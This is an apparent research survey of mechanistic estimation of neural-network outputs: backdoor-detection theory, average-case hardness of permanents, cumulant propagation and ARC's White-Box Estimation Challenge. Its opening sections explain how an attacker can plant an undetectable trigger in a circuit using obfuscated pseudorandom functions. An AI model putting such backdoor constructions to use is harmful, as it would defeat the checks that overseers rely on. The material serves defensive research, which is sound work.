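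If no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish two models, a polynomial-time estimator must return nearly the same answers for both, so it will be wrong about at least one if their expected outputs differ. But the difference must be tiny on any distribution that is easy to sample from, because otherwise sampling could distinguish the models. The theorem therefore does not rule out a weight-based estimator that matches the accuracy sampling reaches in polynomial time. However, it prevents an efficient estimator from certifying that a model has no backdoor, or from reliably giving the probability of a triggered input to within a small relative error.

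### Checking one input at a time

Christiano and colleagues, who worked on the problem at ARC, consider a defender who only has to judge each input as it arrives. They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a 0/1-valued function f from a given class.
2. A random draw from the distribution fixes the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that differs from f at x*, and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
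4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

The defender can read the function's complete description. The trigger must be chosen at random, because if the attacker could choose it before choosing f, the original and altered functions could play symmetrical roles, and no defence would work.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − VC·ε, up to a constant factor on VC·ε, where VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of outputs. To achieve this, the defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs and labels them with the given function. With probability around 80%, f and f* agree on all of them. A learning algorithm uses these examples to predict the output on the suspicious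 input. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the actual output. If VC is one million and ε is one in a billion, the proof gives a failure probability of roughly 1.5%.

This general defence takes exponential time. An efficient version exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn in polynomial time from random examples. For polynomial-size circuits, however, Christiano and colleagues prove that there is no efficient defence if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist. Even when f* differs from f on a single input out of 2^n, a polynomial-time defender can do only negligibly better than guessing, although a defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

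In the proof, f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. To build f*, the attacker removes from the key the information needed to compute the output at x*, and stores the opposite output bit in its place. Obfuscation hides that the circuit treats x* specially. The stored bit looks as random as the correct one to anyone without the removed information, so the defender fails to distinguish f* from f even when given both the circuit and the trigger x*.

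A defender who can read the description of a decision tree needs very little computation. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. When the inputs are uniformly random bits, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches and raise the alarm if the leaf is deep.

For example, suppose both trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε = 2^(−60). A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 30 or more with probability at most 2^(−30), so the probability that it reaches any of the leaves that deep is below one in a million. Let a and b be the depths of the leaves that x* reaches in f and f*. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and these inputs make up at least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs, so a + b is at least 60. The depth a is almost certainly below 30, in which case b is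 above 30 and the defender notices.

The acceptance probability p of a decision tree is just as easy to compute. Each leaf at depth a contributes 2^(−a) if its output is 1, so one pass over the tree gives p exactly, however small p is. Sampling would take at least about 1/p runs.

Networks with few layers lie between decision trees and general circuits. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows logarithmically with the number of inputs. These circuits can compute everything that polynomial-size threshold networks with a fixed number of layers can.

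## Does worst-case hardness carry over to random networks?

Every hard network so far was deliberately designed, either by encoding a formula in the weights or by planting a trigger. Computing the exact average is just as hard for some networks with random weights. But the proof applies only to answers with far more digits than sampling provides, and no known argument shows that sampling accuracy is hard to reach on a typical random network. In the best-studied example, an estimator that always returns zero is more accurate than sampling with any feasible number of samples.

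### Lipton's argument for the permanent

Computing the permanent of an n × n matrix is #P-hard in the worst case. In 1991 Richard Lipton showed that it is equally hard on most matrices, if the entries are integers modulo a large prime. Suppose an algorithm is right on all but a fraction 1/(3n) of these matrices. The following procedure then computes the permanent of any matrix X:

1. Choose a matrix Y uniformly at random and let X(t) = X + tY.
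2. Run the algorithm on X(1), X(2), …, X(n + 1).
3. Find the polynomial q of degree at most n that passes through the n + 1 answers, and return q(0).

Each term of the permanent is a product of n entries, and each entry of X(t) is linear in t, so the permanent of X(t) is a polynomial in t of degree at most n. Its value at t = 0 is the permanent of X. For every other t, X(t) is uniformly random because tY is. The algorithm therefore fails on each of the n + 1 matrices with probability at most 1/(3n), so all its answers are right with probability at least about 2/3. Repeating the procedure with new choices of Y and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

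For example, let X have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and work modulo 7. The permanent of X is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10, which is 3 modulo 7. If Y has rows (2, 5) and (1, 4), the permanents of X(1), X(2) and X(3) are 3, 1 and 4. A polynomial of degree 2 satisfies q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3), which gives 9 − 3 + 4 = 10, again 3 modulo 7.

Theorists call a problem random self-reducible if random instances can be used to solve any instance in this way. *The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics* (Aaronson and Arkhipov, 2010) lists later versions of the argument that tolerate far more mistakes. They query extra points and treat wrong answers like transmission errors in an error-correcting code. The strongest version works even for algorithms that are right on only a 1/poly(n) fraction of matrices.

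### From permanents to networks

Lipton's argument uses only the fact that the permanent is a polynomial of low degree, so it extends to networks with polynomial activations. Take a network with L hidden layers and an activation of degree d. For any fixed input, the output is a polynomial in the weights of degree

D = 1 + d + d² + … + d^L.

Averaging over inputs does not raise the degree, so the expected output is also a polynomial of degree at most D in the weights. For squaring networks with log₂ n hidden layers, D is 2n − 1.

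Gaussian weights require one change, because adding a fixed network to a random one shifts the distribution of the weights. Aaronson and Arkhipov dealt with the same problem for Gaussian matrices by moving along the line

W(t) = (1 − t)R + tW*,

where R is random and W* is the hard case. When t is very small, W(t) has almost the same distribution as R. The procedure runs the algorithm at many small values of t and extrapolates to t = 1. In this way Aaronson and Arkhipov proved that computing the permanent exactly on slightly more than three quarters of Gaussian matrices is #P-hard.

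The same steps work for squaring networks of logarithmic depth, whose expected outputs include permanents. If the layers are wide enough to contain the hard network, with unused weights set to zero, computing the expected output exactly is also #P-hard for typical Gaussian weights. The argument does not cover ReLU networks, because their expected outputs are not polynomials in the weights. It also does not apply to polynomial activations at fixed depth, where an exact polynomial-time method exists even in the worst case.

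### How many digits the argument needs

Extrapolating from small t to t = 1 magnifies errors enormously. If a polynomial of degree D is at most γ in size for t between 0 and Δ, a classical bound due to Chebyshev allows it to reach about

γ·(4/Δ)^D/2

at t = 1. With P weights, W(t) resembles a random network only for t up to about 0.1/√P, assuming that the weights in W* are of typical size.

A squaring network with eight hidden layers of 256 units has about 590,000 weights and degree 511. Extrapolation can multiply an error in the algorithm's estimates by about 10^2,300, so the estimates must be correct to about 2,300 digits for the result to be useful. Sampling with 10,000 runs gives about two correct digits.

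Quantum computing researchers face a smaller version of this gap. In random circuit sampling, a quantum computer applies random operations to n quantum bits and measures the result, and each outcome has a probability of about 2^(−n). To show that ordinary computers can't imitate the experiment, theorists want to prove that estimating a typical outcome's probability to within 2^(−n)/poly(n) is #P-hard. *Exponential improvements to the average-case hardness of BosonSampling* (Bouland, Datta and colleagues, 2024) proved hardness at an error of 2^(−n−O(n^δ)), for any constant δ above zero. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) describes the step from there to 2^(−n)/poly(n) as an open question.

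Closing this gap would still not make it hard to match the accuracy of sampling. When n is large, a typical outcome is so rare that an estimate of zero is more accurate than one from any feasible number of samples.

### Three versions of the permanent problem

The permanent of a matrix V with entries vᵢⱼ is also the expected output of a network with only n inputs. Herbert Ryser's formula, in the form that Aaronson and Arkhipov give, is

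Per(V) = E[x₁x₂⋯xₙ · Πᵢ (vᵢ₁x₁ + … + vᵢₙxₙ)],

where each xⱼ is independently 1 or −1. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the expression inside the average is x₁x₂(ac + bd) + ad + bc. The first part averages to zero, leaving the permanent. Gaussian inputs give the same result, because the formula needs only independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. A first layer with weights V computes the sums, and squaring layers multiply everything together.

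Leonid Gurvits proposed estimating the permanent by sampling this formula. He proved that about 1/ε² samples give an error of at most ε‖V‖^n, where ‖V‖ is the largest factor by which V can stretch a vector. This works well when ‖V‖ is at most 1. But a Gaussian matrix has ‖V‖ close to 2√n, while its permanent is typically about √(n!) in size. For n = 30, the error bound is therefore about 10^15·ε times the size of the permanent.

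Sampling's actual error is smaller than the guarantee but still too large to be useful. Over Gaussian matrices, the square of one run's output averages n^n and the square of the permanent averages n!. The mean squared error is therefore (n^n − n!)/N for N samples and n! for always returning zero. Zero is the better estimate until N exceeds n^n/n! − 1, which is about 8 × 10^11 for n = 30. Averaging over all 2^30 inputs would give the exact answer in only about a billion runs. So although exact computation is #P-hard on these networks, always returning zero can match or beat any feasible number of samples without reading the weights or running the network.

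An estimate with small relative error would be far more informative. Aaronson and Arkhipov conjectured that computing such an estimate of the permanent is #P-hard for most Gaussian matrices (the permanent-of-Gaussians conjecture). They needed this for boson sampling, an experiment in which photons pass through a random arrangement of mirrors and beam splitters. The probability of each outcome depends on the squared permanent of a nearly Gaussian matrix.

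The experiment leads to the problem of estimating the squared permanent to within an additive error of ε·n!. Aaronson and Arkhipov showed that the additive-error and relative-error versions of this problem are equivalent if the permanent is rarely much smaller than √(n!). According to Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, that condition remained unproved for 16 years despite several attempts, including one by Terence Tao.

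Koehler and Leung (2026), in *Anticoncentration of the Permanent in Ginibre Ensembles*, proved that the permanent of an n × n matrix of complex Gaussians has absolute value below ε√(n!) with probability at most a constant times nε². They compared the permanent with the determinant, whose distribution is known exactly because its squared absolute value is a product of independent random variables. For every s ≥ 0, the average of exp(−s|Per|²) is at most the average of exp(−s|Det|²). The first average would be large if the permanent were often close to zero, so this bound limits how often that can happen.

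The conjecture is still open, and *The computational complexity of bosonic Lindbladian fixed points* (November 2026) has to assume it. Aaronson and Arkhipov explained why ordinary extrapolation cannot prove it. The matrix of all ones has permanent n!, far above the typical size of a random matrix's permanent, √(n!). Let q₀ be the polynomial that describes the permanent along a line from a random matrix to the matrix of ones. At n = 30, adding 2^(−n)·q₀ to the polynomial for another target changes the values at the random points by roughly a billionth of their typical size, which an approximate algorithm could not detect. But it changes the value at the target by 2.5 × 10^23, about 15 million times √(30!).

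Bouland and colleagues came much closer by hiding a small hard matrix, with about n^δ rows, inside a large random one. Using a small matrix reduces the degree of the polynomial to about n^δ, so errors grow far less. Their proof assumed that the permanents of real Gaussian matrices are rarely small, and Koehler and Leung have also proved that assumption. The table lists what is known about estimating the squared permanent of a typical Gaussian matrix.

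| Allowed error | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| None | #P-hard |
| n!·exp(−O(n^δ)), for any constant δ > 0 | #P-hard, if the reduction may also use an NP oracle |
| n!/poly(n), or a small relative error | Conjectured to be #P-hard |
| A constant times n! | Easy, because zero is accurate enough for most matrices |

### When the entries have a nonzero mean

A small shift in the distribution can make the permanent easy to approximate in relative error. Eldar and Mehraban (2017), in *Approximating the Permanent of a Random Matrix with Vanishing Mean*, studied Gaussian matrices whose entries have a nonzero mean m that shrinks very slowly as n grows. They found an approximation algorithm that runs in quasipolynomial time, which means n raised to a power of log n. Bouland and colleagues note that computing the permanent exactly remains #P-hard on average for these matrices. This separates exact from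 approximate computation more clearly than the zero-mean case does, because the approximate answers are informative.

Their method starts from the matrix with every entry equal to m, whose permanent is n!·m^n, and gradually adds the random part. A Taylor series for the logarithm of the permanent can follow this change as long as the permanent does not pass through zero on the way. Koehler and Leung (2026), in *Approximating the Permanent of a Random Matrix with Polynomially Small Mean*, showed that it almost never does when m is larger than about n^(−1/3), which gives a polynomial-time algorithm. For m well above n^(−1/4), the first term of the series is enough:

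Per ≈ n!·m^n·exp(S/(nm)),

where S is the sum of the entries' deviations from m. The next term suggests a typical relative error of about 1/(m²√n), or 11% for n = 10,000 and m = 0.3. The estimate takes about n² additions, while sampling Ryser's formula would take exponentially many runs to reach the same relative error.

The method does not extend to mean zero. Koehler and Leung proved that most values of m at which the permanent vanishes are of order n^(−1/2) in size, so these zeros block the path. The algorithm and the permanent-of-Gaussians conjecture may therefore both be right.

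### Why the argument fails for NP

Lipton's argument has no known counterpart for NP-complete problems such as deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1. In 1993 Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow gave evidence that none exists. They considered reductions that choose all their random queries in advance, with each query's distribution depending only on the input's length. If an NP-complete problem had such a reduction to itself, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

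This is because the reduction would provide short proofs of "no" answers. Suppose the verifier knows that 30% of the reduction's queries have the answer "yes". In 10,000 runs with one query each, the number of "yes" answers is almost always between 2,850 and 3,150. A prover who must prove at least 2,850 "yes" answers can falsely claim "no" for at most about 300 queries, or 3% of the runs. The verifier can then answer the original question from the remaining runs. The argument does not apply to the permanent, because nobody knows of short proofs that a permanent has a given value.

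In 2006, Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan extended the result to reductions from an NP-complete problem to any problem in NP. The distribution of the queries may depend on the input, but the queries must still be chosen in advance. Hirahara and Nanashima point out in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* (2021) that such results cover only black-box reductions, which use the average-case algorithm without examining its code.

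Shuichi Hirahara avoided this restriction in 2021. He proved that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, algorithms can solve all of them in the worst case in time 2^(O(n/log n)). If the constant is 1 and the logarithm has base 2, this reduces 2^1000 steps to about 2^100 for n = 1,000. The proof relativizes, meaning it still holds if every algorithm can call the same extra subroutine. Hirahara and Nanashima constructed a subroutine that makes the whole hierarchy easy on average but leaves some problems in NP almost as hard as Hirahara's bound allows. A substantially better bound therefore needs techniques that do not relativize.

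### Impagliazzo's worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with what theorists can prove:

- **Algorithmica:** NP problems are easy even in the worst case.
- **Heuristica:** some instances of NP problems are hard, but no efficient procedure generates them with noticeable probability.
- **Pessiland:** efficient procedures can generate hard instances, but there are no one-way functions, so nobody can generate hard instances together with their solutions.
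- **Minicrypt:** one-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not.
- **Cryptomania:** public-key encryption exists too.

Hidden-trigger networks, whose designer knows an input that makes them output 1, are possible only in Minicrypt and Cryptomania. In Pessiland, someone could still draw random networks for which it is hard to decide whether the output is ever 1, but they would not know the answers themselves. In Heuristica, some efficient algorithm answers this question correctly for most networks drawn from any distribution that is easy to sample from.

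Nobody has excluded Heuristica or Pessiland. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) reduced the problem of excluding Pessiland to closing a small gap between two approximation factors. The factors describe how accurately an algorithm must estimate the length of the shortest program that correctly labels almost all of a set of random examples. Both depend on ℓ, which measures how much help an algorithm needs to generate those examples. NP is hard on average exactly when estimating the length to within a factor of ℓ^(1−o(1)) is hard on average. One-way functions exist exactly when estimating it to within a factor of Cℓ, where C is a constant, is also hard on average.

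Pessiland is impossible if and only if average-case hardness at the smaller factor implies hardness at the larger one. The two factors are close, but Hirahara and Nanashima warn that closing the gap will take new ideas. Their proof relies on an NP-hardness result that cannot be extended to the larger factor unless "no" answers to NP problems have a kind of proof that researchers don't expect to exist.

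Even a proof that excluded Heuristica would not settle whether the problem is hard for Gaussian weights. It would show only that some distribution of instances is hard, and that distribution might be highly artificial. For example, Aaronson and Arkhipov note that encoding random matrices modulo a prime easily gives a distribution of complex matrices for which approximating the permanent is #P-hard on average. Proving the same for Gaussian entries is the difficult part.

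### When random networks behave like random functions

A plausible source of hard random networks is an architecture whose outputs on different inputs are almost unrelated. Dunbar and Aaronson identified the activations that have this effect in very wide networks. They study networks with independent Gaussian weights and no biases, and scale the weights so that the typical size of the signals stays the same from layer to layer. Take two fixed inputs, neither a multiple of the other, and let c be the correlation over random weights between the values that a unit receives on them. As the depth grows, c tends to zero exactly when the activation function φ is nonlinear and satisfies

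E[φ(z)] = 0

for a standard Gaussian z.

The proof follows c from one layer to the next. In the limit of infinite width, the values that a unit receives on the two inputs are Gaussians z₁ and z₂ with correlation c. The correlation in the next layer is

C(c) = E[φ(z₁)φ(z₂)]/E[φ(z)²].

Expanding φ in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another for Gaussian inputs, turns C into a power series

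C(c) = p₀ + p₁c + p₂c² + …,

with nonnegative coefficients that add up to 1. The first coefficient is p₀ = E[φ(z)]²/E[φ(z)²]. If the activation has mean zero, then p₀ = 0 and C(c) is smaller than c for every c between 0 and 1, so the correlation shrinks at every layer. Otherwise C(0) is positive, and even unrelated inputs become correlated.

For ReLU, E[φ(z)] = 1/√(2π) and E[φ(z)²] = 1/2, so p₀ = 1/π, or about 0.32. The full formula is

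C(c) = (√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c)·c)/π.

With ReLU, a correlation that starts at c = 0 rises to 0.32, 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68 over four layers and eventually approaches 1. Tanh has mean zero because it is odd. Its first coefficient p₁ is about 0.93, so a small correlation shrinks by about 7% per layer. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU also makes its mean zero, with p₁ about 0.73. The table shows the infinite-width correlations for two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5.

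| Activation | After 10 layers | After 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| tanh | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| ReLU minus 1/√(2π) | 0.05 | 0.0000002 |

The average can be easy to estimate even when outputs are nearly independent. A tanh network without biases is an odd function, so its expected output over Gaussian inputs is exactly zero for every choice of weights. But the expected output of a random ReLU network depends on its weights. With four hidden layers and a linear output, the average accounts for about 68% of the output's mean square, because two random inputs in many dimensions are almost uncorrelated. Estimating it as zero gives a variance-normalised error of about 0.68/0.32 = 2.1, which is worse than using a single sample.

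Any hardness in networks with zero-mean activations is therefore more likely to involve rare events. Dunbar and Aaronson propose these networks as test cases for ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, which concerns short explanations of such events. Their theorem describes the outputs on a fixed set of inputs when the weights are random, so it does not show that the networks are hard to analyse. An estimator has the weights and may find patterns in them that the outputs do not reveal.

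The theorem also requires the width to grow exponentially with depth. At finite width n, the distribution of the outputs differs from the infinite-width limit by terms of order 1/n, and these must be smaller than a correlation that shrinks exponentially with depth. Leaving out constants, the last entry in the table would need a width of about 5 million. The proof also relies on an approximation that neglects terms of order 1/n². A network of polynomial size can satisfy the width condition only if its depth is logarithmic, and the theorem then guarantees only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small. Random reversible circuits, ARC's original test case, achieve exponentially small dependence at polynomial size.

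## On which random networks has sampling been beaten?

Estimating the average output from the weights beats sampling on wide random MLPs with only a few hidden layers. Wu and colleagues proved this in May 2026 for polynomial activations. In their experiments on ReLU networks 256 units wide, their estimator needed 10 to 1,000 times less computation than sampling for the same accuracy. The advantage shrinks with depth, and in a public contest on 32-layer networks, the best methods were mostly variations of sampling.

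### Cumulant propagation

The estimator uses cumulant propagation, a method that ARC introduced in 2022. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the units' values one layer at a time. The mean at the last layer is the estimate.

If the values were always jointly Gaussian, their means and covariances would describe them completely. ReLU outputs are not Gaussian, and cumulants measure the difference. The first-order cumulant κ[X] is the mean of X, and the second-order cumulant κ[X, Y] is the covariance of X and Y. The partition formula defines the higher orders. For three values it is

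E[XYZ] = κ[X]κ[Y]κ[Z] + κ[X]κ[Y, Z] + κ[Y]κ[X, Z] + κ[Z]κ[X, Y] + κ[X, Y, Z],

which fixes κ[X, Y, Z] once the other terms are known. For Gaussian values, every cumulant of order three or higher is zero. If X is the output of a ReLU unit with a standard Gaussian input, κ[X, X, X] is 0.33.

A wide layer brings the distribution of values back towards a Gaussian. Each unit in the next layer sums n outputs with random weights of size about 1/√n. If the outputs were independent, the third cumulant of this sum would have n terms of size n^(−3/2) with random signs, so it would typically be of order 1/n. The fifth and sixth cumulants would be of order 1/n². An estimator can therefore ignore all cumulants above some order K, and the resulting error shrinks as the width grows.

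Each layer takes two steps. The linear step is exact. If Z = WX, then

κ[Zᵢ, Zⱼ] = Σ WᵢₐWⱼᵦ κ[Xₐ, Xᵦ],

where the sum runs over all a and b. Cumulants of order k follow the same rule with k copies of the weight matrix.

The activation step is approximate. It writes the activation function as a series of Hermite polynomials, which for ReLU and a standard Gaussian z begins

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

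The general formula for the new cumulants is a sum over diagrams, which show how terms from different units' series combine. The algorithm keeps only the largest contributions. For two standard Gaussians with correlation c, the formula gives

Cov[ReLU(z₁), ReLU(z₂)] = c/4 + c²/(4π) + c⁴/(48π) + …

Two units in a layer of width 256 typically have a correlation of about 1/√256, or 0.06. At that correlation, the first term alone is accurate to about 2%, and the algorithm uses only that term when K = 2.

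The same shortcut fails for the variance of a single unit, where c = 1. The first term is 0.25, but the true variance is 0.34 at any network width. To avoid this error, the algorithm also expands powers of the activation function. For K = 2, it computes the averages of ReLU(z) and ReLU(z)² from exact formulas and uses them to calculate the variance. For larger K, it estimates cumulants of powers, such as κ[X², Y], which Wu and colleagues call power cumulants, and uses them to derive the cumulants with repeated units.

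When K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one number from the next order up, the part that does not cancel when multiplied by the next layer's random weights. For K = 1, this number is the layer's total variance. When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling as width increased, and the estimator was no longer competitive with sampling.

### A worked example

Consider a network with two Gaussian inputs and the output

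ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)).

The two weighted sums in the first layer are standard Gaussians with correlation 0.6, so each first-layer output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The means cancel in the last unit, so its input has mean zero. If that input were Gaussian with variance v, the expected output would be √(v/(2π)).

With K = 1, the algorithm ignores covariances. It takes v = 2 × 0.341 = 0.682, which gives an estimate of 0.329. With K = 2, it estimates the covariance of the first-layer outputs as 0.6/4 = 0.15. This reduces v to 0.682 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382 and the estimate to 0.246. The exact answer is

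√(1 − 0.6)/(2√π) = 0.178.

The output's variance on one random input is 0.129, so the K = 1 estimate is about as accurate as sampling with 6 runs, and the K = 2 estimate is about as accurate as sampling with 28.

Most of the remaining error comes from treating the last unit's input as Gaussian. Even with the exact covariance of 0.180, the estimate would fall only to 0.227. The input is exactly zero whenever both first-layer sums are negative, which happens 35% of the time. In a wide network, each such input adds up hundreds of first-layer outputs, so the Gaussian approximation is far better.

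### The two theorems

A higher K gives a more accurate estimate but takes longer. At width 256, there are 16.8 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. The factorized version of the algorithm stores the cumulants as products of smaller arrays, which takes about n^(K−1) numbers instead of n^K. It gives the same answer about n times faster when K is at least 3. The table shows how error and time depend on the width n at a fixed depth, ignoring constant factors.

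| K | Average squared error | Time, basic version | Time, factorized version | Time for sampling to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

The theorems of Wu and colleagues assume a fixed number of hidden layers, fixed polynomial activations, and independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/n. As n goes to infinity, the target error ε may shrink, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. They prove that:

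- The basic version achieves an average squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², which matches sampling.
- If ε² is of order 1/n² or smaller, the factorized version needs only n/ε², so it is faster than sampling by a factor of the width.

The guaranteed gain is smaller than some rows of the table suggest because K has to be a whole number. A target just below 1/n³ requires K = 4, which takes n⁴ steps in the factorized version, while sampling takes only slightly more than n⁵. The condition on ε² is there for a similar reason. Factorization does not speed up K = 2, so any target between 1/n and 1/n² takes n³ steps.

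Both results hold on average over random weights, so they do not contradict the worst-case limits based on SETH. Wu and colleagues believe their proofs can be extended to other activations, including ReLU.

### Experiments on ReLU networks

The theorems leave out constant factors, so they do not show how wide a network must be for the method to beat sampling. Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks between 4 and 256 units wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers and five random draws of the weights for each size. They estimated the true averages by sampling each network about 17 billion times.

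At width 256, the factorized versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. The activations tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, gave similar results to ReLU.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. But the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the Alignment Research Center did not seriously try to optimise its code for the hardware.

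The method did especially well on rare events. In this test, the last layer outputs 1 when a weighted sum exceeds 3, and the estimator, with K = 3, uses about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities around 1.8 in a million, a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695. Sampling would need about six million runs for the same relative error. The estimator also beat every other method tested until the probability was almost 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

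However, the event in this test is an unusually large sum of many small contributions, and low-order cumulants describe such sums well. A planted trigger that switches on for a single input would barely change those cumulants. The test therefore supports using the method for the tails of random networks but not for hidden triggers.

### Why depth and narrow layers are harder

Wide random networks are an easy case because their weights are independent. Most contributions to the higher cumulants have random signs and largely cancel, so the estimator needs little beyond a few low-order cumulants. It also needs no explanation of structure in the weights, because random weights have none.

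Depth weakens this advantage because each layer moves the values a little further from Gaussian. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with L hidden layers, the variance-normalised error is at most c(L/n)^K, where the constant c depends on K. In their experiments at width 256, the error grew roughly as L^K. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the error by about 16 when K = 4, while the error of sampling with a given number of runs does not increase.

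If the depth grows in proportion to the width, L/n stays the same and wider networks are no easier. Whether any mechanistic estimator can match sampling in that case is an open problem. Wu and colleagues believe an estimator whose error does not grow with depth is possible, but they have not found one.

A second open problem is the case where the width stays fixed and ε shrinks towards zero. Sampling can reach any accuracy if it runs for long enough. Raising K is the only way to improve the cumulant method, but on narrow networks it sometimes makes the estimate worse. The theorems do not apply here because they allow ε to shrink only as the network gets wider.

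### Averages of random products

ARC has also matched sampling on several random problems that are simpler than deep networks. In each of them, the output is a product of k factors,

F(c₁, x)·F(c₂, x)·…·F(c_k, x),

where x is the random input and the random parameters c₁, …, c_k stay fixed, like weights. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes three cases.

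In the first case, each factor is 1 when x lies in a random half-space and 0 otherwise. The average is the probability that a Gaussian input activates all k units of a single ReLU layer.

The second case is the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. Each constraint holds with probability 7/8, so a first guess for k constraints is (7/8)^k. The exact value depends on which variables the constraints share. Two constraints that share no variable both hold with probability 49/64, or 76.6%. If they share one variable, the probability is 78.1% when it has the same sign in both and 75% when it has opposite signs.

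The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the product after each step. Because the distribution of the remaining factors is known, it can calculate which parts of the current product are likely to affect the final average. It keeps those and drops the rest. Cumulant propagation works the same way, with layers in place of factors. ARC reports that the method roughly matches or beats sampling for half-spaces and 3-SAT, up to logarithmic factors.

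The third case is the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones, where the method is further behind sampling. The problem is trivial if the entries are 1 and −1 instead. The n! products in the permanent are then uncorrelated, so the square of their average is typically about 1/n!, or 4 × 10^(−19) for n = 20. Always returning zero therefore beats any feasible amount of sampling, as it does for Gaussian matrices.

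ARC hoped to prove that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling. It compared them by cumulative squared error, the sum of an estimator's squared errors as its budget grows. Sampling has an expected squared error of σ²/N after N samples, so its sum is σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. For the sum to be finite, the squared error must fall faster than 1/N, by roughly a logarithmic factor.

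In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report estimators with a finite sum for three problems. The first two are the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random k-SAT formula, and sums of products of entries from random tensors (arrays with any number of indices). The third is the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operators, for which the result holds even in the worst case.

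They also report that the general conjecture is very likely false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related statement about the number of queries an estimator makes, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it. The counterexample is a long chain of random maps applied in turn to a random starting state. Extending the counterexample from queries to computing time may require a hardness assumption.

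The counterexample rules out a guaranteed speed-up over sampling, but it does not rule out matching sampling. Hilton and colleagues regard it as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle. It mainly undermines ARC's plan to find mechanistic estimators by searching for ones with a finite sum, a property that is precisely defined, while "mechanistic" is still defined only informally. The search would have been imperfect anyway, because quasi-Monte Carlo often has a finite sum too and is not mechanistic.

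### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, opened a public contest to improve on ARC's estimator. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each unit in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

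An entry's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the compute budget it uses, and lower scores are better. AIcrowd's scoring rules set a minimum multiplier of 0.1, so using less than 10% of the budget doesn't lower the score further. The table combines the settings in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The budget is in floating-point operations per network.

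| Round | Width | Layers | Budget | Equivalent number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10^10 | about 65,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10^11 | about 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10^12 | about 65,500 |

How well an analytic method compares with sampling depends heavily on the budget. For the warm-up networks, AIcrowd gives a typical squared error of 0.83 for answering zero and 0.00075 for a simple version of the K = 1 method. The mean square of an output is about 1, so its variance is about 0.17, and sampling needs about 230 runs to reach an error of 0.00075. The K = 1 method takes about as much computation as a few runs, so it easily beats sampling at that accuracy. But with the full budget, sampling reaches an error of about 2.6 × 10^(−6), and an analytic method needs a higher K to compete.

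The leading entries in the warm-up round appear to have combined the factorized K = 3 algorithm with small trained networks that corrected its estimates.

Phase 1 made the networks four times deeper, and sampling did better. AIcrowd reports that the best methods in that phase "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The only more detailed figures come from contestants and are unofficial. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published methods, reports that the K = 3 algorithm's advantage over sampling falls from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32 layers.

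Many of the strongest documented entries used cubature, which averages the network's outputs over a fixed, carefully spread set of inputs. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output. The expected output is therefore the average length of a Gaussian input times the average output over all directions. The most popular design has 66,048 directions, consisting of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular vectors, plus the negative of each vector. Vectors from different sets have an inner product of 1/16 or −1/16. Averaging over this design is exact for every polynomial of degree five or less.

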